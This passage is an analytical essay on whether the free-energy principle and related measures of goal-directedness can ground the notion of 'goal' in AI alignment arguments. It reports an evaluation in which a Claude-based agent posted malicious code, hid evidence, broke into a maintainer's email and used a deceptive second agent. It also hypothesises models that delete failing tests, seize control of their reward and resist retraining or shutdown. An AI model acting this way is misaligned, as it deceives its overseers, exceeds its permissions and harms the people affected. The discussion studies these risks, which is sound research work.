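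Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, instead compare systems by the size of the largest goals they can pursue in space and time, which they call a "cognitive light cone". A bacterium's cone covers the sugar nearby, while a human's can include stabilizing food prices over the coming century. A honeybee can navigate over long distances but may not look far into the future. Systems that keep a single quantity near a set point have the smallest cones, so on this view a thermostat has a goal, though a tiny one.

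William James's idea that intelligence consists in reaching a fixed goal by variable means suggests an experiment. A newt's kidney tubule normally has eight to ten cells around its circumference. When researchers gave newts extra copies of their genome, the cells grew larger and fewer of them formed a tubule of the usual size. When the cells were enormous, a single one bent around itself to leave the same opening. The outcome stayed the same while the means changed, which is evidence of a goal that doesn't depend on where anyone draws the Markov blanket. A stone gives no such evidence, because it settles at the new temperature when moved to a colder room.

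The table applies these criteria to four systems. A thermostat ranks above a bacterium on the criteria closest to the principle, but some of the results on those criteria would change with a different partition or a coarser description.

| Criterion | Source | Pebble | Thermostat | Bacterium | Planning animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has active states | The principle's definitions, once someone chooses a partition | Yes, if warm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
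| Conservative (no noise in its own states) | Extra assumption | Nearly | Nearly | No | Only in a coarse description |
| Strange (actions reach the interior only through the senses) | Extra assumption about wiring | No | Yes | No, because of noise | Depends on the partition and on ignoring noise |
| Adaptive active inference | Added | No | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Temporal depth | Added | None | None | Very short, if any | Long |
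| Operational closure and precariousness | Added from enactivism | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agency as López-Díaz and Gershenson define it | Independent of the principle | No | No | Perhaps, in a primitive form | Yes |
| Same outcome by varied means | Independent of the principle | No | Same outcome, but only one means | To a limited extent | Yes |

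## What alignment arguments need from the word "goal"

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and many arguments about it concern goals. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training language models, lectured on alignment in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of an AI takeover, in which "AI systems pursuing goals" would be in control and nobody could stop them. Christiano put the risk at roughly 50% over the next three years if development continues as fast as possible.

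Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make highly rated answers more likely. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that this rewards a high score and not real help. Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid the evidence, broke into the maintainer's email and set up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request.

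The argument is that training selects behaviour that scores well, and more than one goal can produce that behaviour. A trained system may therefore have a goal its developers did not intend, and pursue it in new situations by means they would not accept. Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, describes, for example, an agent that maximizes its long-term reward. Such an agent has an incentive to take complete control of that reward if it can confidently do so, and complete control requires blocking human control.

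For this argument to work, "goal" has to do four things:

- It must be false of some systems. If everything has a goal, it is no warning that an AI has one.
- It must help predict what a system will do in situations it has not met before.
- It must distinguish goals that led to the same behaviour during training.
- It must explain why a system would use certain means, such as gaining resources or resisting change.

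Self-evidencing does badly on the first requirement because many stones also qualify as self-evidencing. The principle excludes some systems, but for reasons unrelated to what they pursue, such as their being far from equilibrium.

### Helping and scoring

Suppose a company trains a model to repair faulty programs. An automatic grader runs tests on each repaired program and gives a high score if it passes. During training the model cannot alter the tests, and only working programs pass. A model whose goal is to help the user will try to repair the program, and so will a model whose goal is to score highly. If each succeeds nine times in ten, then for both models a working program with a high score has a surprisal of 0.11 nats, and a faulty program with a low score has a surprisal of 2.30 nats.

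After release, the model works on computers where it can also edit the tests. The helper still repairs the program, but the scorer may delete the tests that fail. Surprisal over the training states cannot distinguish the two models, because their densities are the same. It also gives the wrong prediction for the scorer. No tests were deleted in training, so a state with deleted tests would be more surprising to the scorer than any state in its training, and by step 5 the scorer should avoid it.

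A defender could point out that noise gives every state some probability. Perhaps a fault unlocks the tests once in a billion training runs, and only the scorer then deletes them. The exact densities would differ, but someone who watched a million runs would almost certainly see no difference.

Graders also make mistakes during training. Suppose the scorer can get a high score without repairing the program in 10 of 1,000 tasks, and does so. It repairs the program in the other 990 and gets a high score for those too. A high score with a working program then has a surprisal of 0.01, and a high score with a faulty one has a surprisal of 4.6. Under step 5, the scorer therefore strongly prefers its programs to work, although it does not care whether they do. The difference in surprisal only reflects how seldom it could get a high score with a faulty program.

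The path-based version of the principle can represent the difference between the two models, because a system's drift also covers situations outside training. On a computer with unlocked tests, the scorer's most probable path is to delete the tests, and the helper's is to repair the program. But to find that path, a researcher needs to know the drift in that situation, which means already knowing how the model will behave there. Running the model on such a computer would be a good way to find out, but the result would come from watching the model rather than from the principle.

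### Gaining resources and resisting change

The alignment argument explains why an AI would resist being switched off by pointing to its goals about the future. Self-evidencing may seem to explain this better, since a system that keeps to its characteristic states appears to protect itself. But in the alignment argument, a model that aims for high scores in the future has a reason to stop people from replacing it or changing its grader, while one that aims only at its present answer has much less reason to do so. Cohen lists such short-sightedness among the possible remedies, along with pessimism and imitating humans, but warns that they all seem to make a system less capable.

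Persistence leads to different predictions. If developers retrain a model every week, retraining is part of its usual history, so by step 5 the model should prefer that the retraining continue. A scorer would resist retraining if it expected its scores to fall as a result. Persistence also doesn't explain why a system would pursue resources. A cell has to take in food to persist, but a stone outlasts most cells without taking in anything.

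### A thermostat, a stored model and an agent

The goal that the free-energy principle attributes to an AI system depends on where we draw the system's boundary, and software allows several choices. For a language model, the boundary could contain only the weights, which are the numbers adjusted in training, often many billions of them. It could contain a single run, in which a computer uses the weights to answer one question and can then discard the intermediate results. It could also contain an agent, which combines the model with a program that carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results to it, along with the model's notes from earlier steps.

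| System | Boundary around | Resulting goal |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The metal strip, with the heater as its active state | The strip's usual temperature |
| Thermostat | The plastic case | To stay intact on the wall |
| Stored model | The weights | None, because the weights do not respond to anything |
| Stored model | The calculation of one answer | To follow the most likely path from question to answer |
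| Agent with memory | The model's working state and its notes | To be in the states that fill most of its run |
| Agent with memory | The agent and its user together | To continue their usual way of working |

Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 °C. During a hot July the room stays at 27 °C and the heating never comes on, so the strip's usual temperature for that month, and therefore its preferred one, is 27 °C. The engineer who installed the thermostat would say its goal is still 20 °C, and could predict that the heating will come on during a cold night.

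The stored weights persist because storage hardware corrects errors and staff keep copies. Answering a question leaves them unchanged, so, like the insulated metal block, they encode no beliefs and do not count as the inside of a particle. This is one case where the principle attributes no goal, which is sensible for a file on a disk. But that result depends only on the weights staying fixed, so it doesn't change even when an agent that uses them breaks into someone's email.

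When a model calculates a single answer, its internal states change, with the question as its sensory states and the answer as its active states. The calculation ends within seconds and never reaches a steady state, so only the path-based version of the free-energy principle applies. If the model's most likely answer to a sum is wrong, the preferred path includes that wrong answer.

Suppose the agent spends six hours copying a database, takes one minute to confirm that the copy is complete, and halts. It spends 360 times as long copying as confirming, so step 5 implies that it prefers copying, by 5.9 nats, to having finished. Its user would say that its goal is to finish. Achieving that goal ends the agent's run, so it can't be a goal of persisting.

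The path-based reply is that the agent prefers to finish because finishing lies on its most probable path. This is right about finishing, but if the agent usually garbles the dates in the database, garbled dates lie on the same path, and the reply implies that the agent prefers those too. A user therefore can't learn from the path whether the agent is trying to copy the dates correctly.

The two accounts also differ on interruption. An agent whose goal is to copy the database has a reason to avoid being switched off after three hours but not once the copy is complete, while an agent whose goal is to keep running has the same reason at both times. Testers could interrupt an agent at each point and compare its reactions. They would also have to decide where the agent is, because a program can move it between machines. Demski's objection about the cat applies here, since no fixed set of memory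 chips contains the agent throughout its run.

### Language models as atypical active-inference agents

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) draws a much wider boundary. It treats the text a model learns from as the model's sensory states and the text the model produces as its active states. Training then corresponds to perception, because it adjusts the model to make the training text less surprising. The model's outputs act on the world when people publish them, carry out plans the model suggested, or connect the model to other software. Some of the effects eventually appear in later models' training text.

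In 2023 this loop was slow and mostly open. Developers trained a new generation about once a year, and little of what a model did in use came back to its successor. Kulveit and colleagues name three ways to close the loop, in order of increasing tightness:

1. Developers leave a model's published outputs in the training data of the next model.
2. They use conversations with a model to fine-tune later versions of it.
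3. They update a model continuously from its outputs and users' responses.

Successive models would also have to be similar enough to identify with one another. Kulveit and colleagues expect a closed loop to make models more aware of themselves. They compare a model to a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras and could wave a hand to find out which figure on the screens is them. They also expect models to start changing the world to match their predictions, even if nobody intends it.

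This claim concerns particular machines and could turn out to be false, unlike the claim that every persisting thing has a goal. Part of the loop has since closed within single runs, because an agent now sees the result of each command before it writes the next. However, *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (Byrnes, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that prediction alone will lead to action. A learner can correct a failed prediction because it sees what happened instead. After a failed action, it doesn't see which action would have worked, so it needs a different method, such as trial and error.

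Suppose a model predicts that house prices will rise, readers believe it and buy houses, and prices rise. If developers add the resulting news to the training data, the next model learns to predict the rise. Ordinary training on that text does not reward the earlier model for causing the rise. That reward would have to come from something else, such as developers keeping the models whose forecasts come true. Closing this feedback loop could therefore produce the behaviour that Kulveit and colleagues expect, depending on how developers train and select models.

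### The dispute over whether the principle helps

Byrnes, who works on AI safety, accepts that parts of the brain predict sensations and learn from their errors. He objects to the principle as a theory of everything the brain does. He accepts that a tautology can be useful, since physicists who avoided Noether's theorem, for example, would end up rederiving it. But he has never found a claim about the brain's algorithms that was easier to state with the principle than without it.

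He also denies that the principle implies organisms learn about their surroundings. An organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment would have nothing to learn and might have no means of learning, but the principle would still apply to it.

Byrnes sets a quiz about thermostats to show how the vocabulary can mislead. One question is what happens if two thermostats control one heater. Suppose they are set to 19 and 21 °C. The room settles near 19 if the heater runs only when both call for heat, and near 21 if it runs when either does. Someone who thinks of the thermostats as making conflicting predictions might expect the room to settle near 20. A defender could get the right answer by including the wiring in the generative model, but would first have to work out what the wiring does.

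Byrnes objects most to using "prediction" for both a thermostat and a weather-forecasting supercomputer. Only the supercomputer was designed to produce a signal that matches a later one. The difference matters for alignment because a system that can forecast the results of several plans can get around an obstacle in ways its developers never considered.

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) defends the principle as a general framework. It argues that safety researchers need concepts that apply to any design, because nobody knows what design the first very capable AI will have. Control theory suits machines that engineers have designed, but it is incomplete for brains and neural networks, which grow or learn. Active inference, which treats a goal as a belief about the future, is also more general than some rivals because it includes one form of reinforcement learning as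 a special case.

The reply nevertheless concedes that the principle alone is not a theory of agency, because in the path-based version internal states encode beliefs about the present but not about the future. Active inference adds beliefs about the future as an assumption, and the reply recommends treating active inference as "merely inspired by" the principle. This is a reasonable defence of the modelling method, but it means that goals are no longer derived from persistence.

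*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* cites an experiment by Kagan and colleagues as evidence that the principle is useful. In the experiment, neurons growing on an array of electrodes appeared to learn the video game Pong within five minutes. The researchers based their design on active inference, and the cultures needed structured feedback about their actions to learn. The result supports a specific hypothesis about how neurons respond to feedback, but it has no bearing on stones, which would satisfy the principle without learning.

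In the comments on Byrnes's post, one reader argues that the research aims at a good definition of an agent, which reinforcement learning does not supply. The reader says that any part of any physical system can be described mathematically as an ideal reinforcement learner. This is a fair point, and it agrees with McGregor's finding that goals fit almost anything if the observer may choose them freely. Byrnes replies that he would like to see a definition that counts him as an agent but excludes rocks and flames. He would then try to restate it without the free-energy principle, and if he couldn't, he would consider that the first good reason to use the principle.

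It is hard to exclude rocks by their boundaries, because a rock's boundary is often clearer and lasts longer than an animal's. One could require an agent to exchange at least some minimum amount of information with its surroundings, but less than pure noise would carry. This would exclude most rocks, but it would also rank a busy network cable above a chess player, who may announce only forty moves in an afternoon.

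The same reader proposes using the principle for safety. Researchers would record how people act in some area and what results, then train an agent to reproduce that distribution of actions and outcomes. They could then shift the outcomes slightly towards better ones while keeping the distribution of actions fixed, which should discourage drastic measures. Byrnes replies that many human actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible, and that new inventions lead to outcomes missing from the records. The proposal also requires designers to choose the distribution, and an agent that matches it in familiar cases could still behave differently in others, as the scorer did.

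### Measures that can return "no goal"

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways to describe a system. A description as a device lists how it responds to each input. A description as an agent names something that it tries to achieve. If *D* and *A* are the probabilities that the two kinds of description give to the observed behaviour, and the observer starts with even odds, then

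*P*(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room at 20" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo can play well without looking ahead, but it is still easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

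In their test domain, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, each move depends on its last move and what is in front of it. If it is an agent, it usually takes a shortest route to one of the balloons. Suppose there is only one balloon, and the triangle reaches it after moving ten steps down a corridor. Their formulas give *A* = 0.091 and *D* = 0.001, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 99 per cent. If it instead passes the balloon's doorway after five steps and keeps going, *A* falls to about 0.0000015 and *D* is 0.0035, so the probability that it is an agent is 0.04 per cent.

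The rule "keep walking" also describes the first walk perfectly. The test still favours a goal because its device descriptions give simple rules no advantage over complicated ones. Orseau and colleagues also discuss giving shorter descriptions more weight, which could reverse the result. The result therefore depends on the observer's set of descriptions, but once the observer has fixed that set, the behaviour can count against a goal.

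MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with pure chance instead. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, asks how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal. When the goal is known, one can write it as

MEG = max over *β* of E[ Σ ( ln *π*_β(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *s* is the situation, *d* is the decision and *n* is the number of options. *π*_β is the probability that a system pursuing the goal would make that decision, and *β* is how reliably it chooses the better options. The sum runs over all the decisions, and E averages over the system's actual behaviour.

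In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, while a random guess has −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. A system also scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. The measure does not distinguish seeking an outcome from avoiding it, so a mouse that always runs away from cheese also scores 0.69.

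MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simulated grid world from one square to four. The score of the best policy fell, because an easier target is more likely to be reached without trying. Lying still is about as easy as a target can be, so a stone's persistence in lying still is very weak evidence of a goal.

The score still depends on which decisions and outcomes the observer chooses. If warming and cooling count as a stone's two options, the stone scores 0.69 for the goal of reaching room temperature, because it always takes the option that brings it closer. A comparison with devices, as in Orseau's method, would show that this goal adds nothing to the law of heat flow. MacDermott and colleagues note that, similarly, any deterministic system can score the maximum for the goal of producing exactly the outputs it does.

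The measure also cannot distinguish the helper from the scorer during training. If repairs and high scores always coincide, both goals predict the decisions equally well and get the same value on the measure. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation may distinguish true goals from accidental ones, and unlocking the tests is such a change.

One could rank active-inference models by the same score. Suppose a modeller gives the mouse a preferred probability of 0.8 for cheese. The mouse sees where the cheese is and has nothing to learn, so the expected free energy of each move is the surprisal of its outcome, which is 0.22 for going towards the cheese and 1.61 for going away. Such models commonly make the probability of an action proportional to exp(−expected free energy), so this one predicts that the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its score is also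 0.19.

Active inference can do better than a model with an ordinary reward only where the two make different predictions. To test this, the maze could contain a second box whose contents vary but never include cheese. An active-inference mouse would sometimes look inside just to find out what was there, but a mouse that wanted only cheese would not. The modeller should fix the preferences before the trial, since preferences chosen afterwards can fit almost any behaviour.

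The principle's own rule, that preferred outcomes are the usual ones, can be tested too. It happens to work for the first mouse, which gets cheese 80 per cent of the time. But if a trapdoor removed the cheese nine times in ten, the mouse would get it on only 8 per cent of its runs. The rule would then imply that the mouse preferred to go without cheese, even though it kept running towards it.

### Tests on language models

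Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate what a model can do from how fully it uses its abilities. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 18 cm, and its towers average 17.1 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17.1 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 0.7. A less skilled model can still score 1 if it does as well as its skill allows.

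In the tests, each measurement of a block had a random error, so a careful builder would measure several times. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block again, then continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and the models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

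Much stronger models have appeared since those tests in the spring of 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the method still applies. It can show that a model is hardly pursuing its task. However, it covers only goals stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model may be balancing these against goals from its training, such as keeping its answers short, so a low score could mean either a weak goal or a competing one.

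Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to distinguishing between goals that coincide. They had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference to the model's performance, so "reach the goal square" predicted its behaviour in layouts it had not seen.

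In some mazes, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door before it could reach the square. It succeeded every time, but this can't show whether it valued the key only as a means, because it couldn't reach the square without the key. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still reached the square in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of them, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. It might have been somewhat attracted to keys, or it might have reasoned badly about whether it needed one.

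Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that try to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the agent and the goal square, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some apparent mistakes may have been sensible moves on a faulty map. They argue that behaviour alone is not enough to identify a system's goal, because a system with an unintended goal might behave well whenever doing so served that goal. Their probes recover the model's estimate of where the square it was told to reach is, but a probe for the scorer would have to find a goal that nobody put in the prompt.
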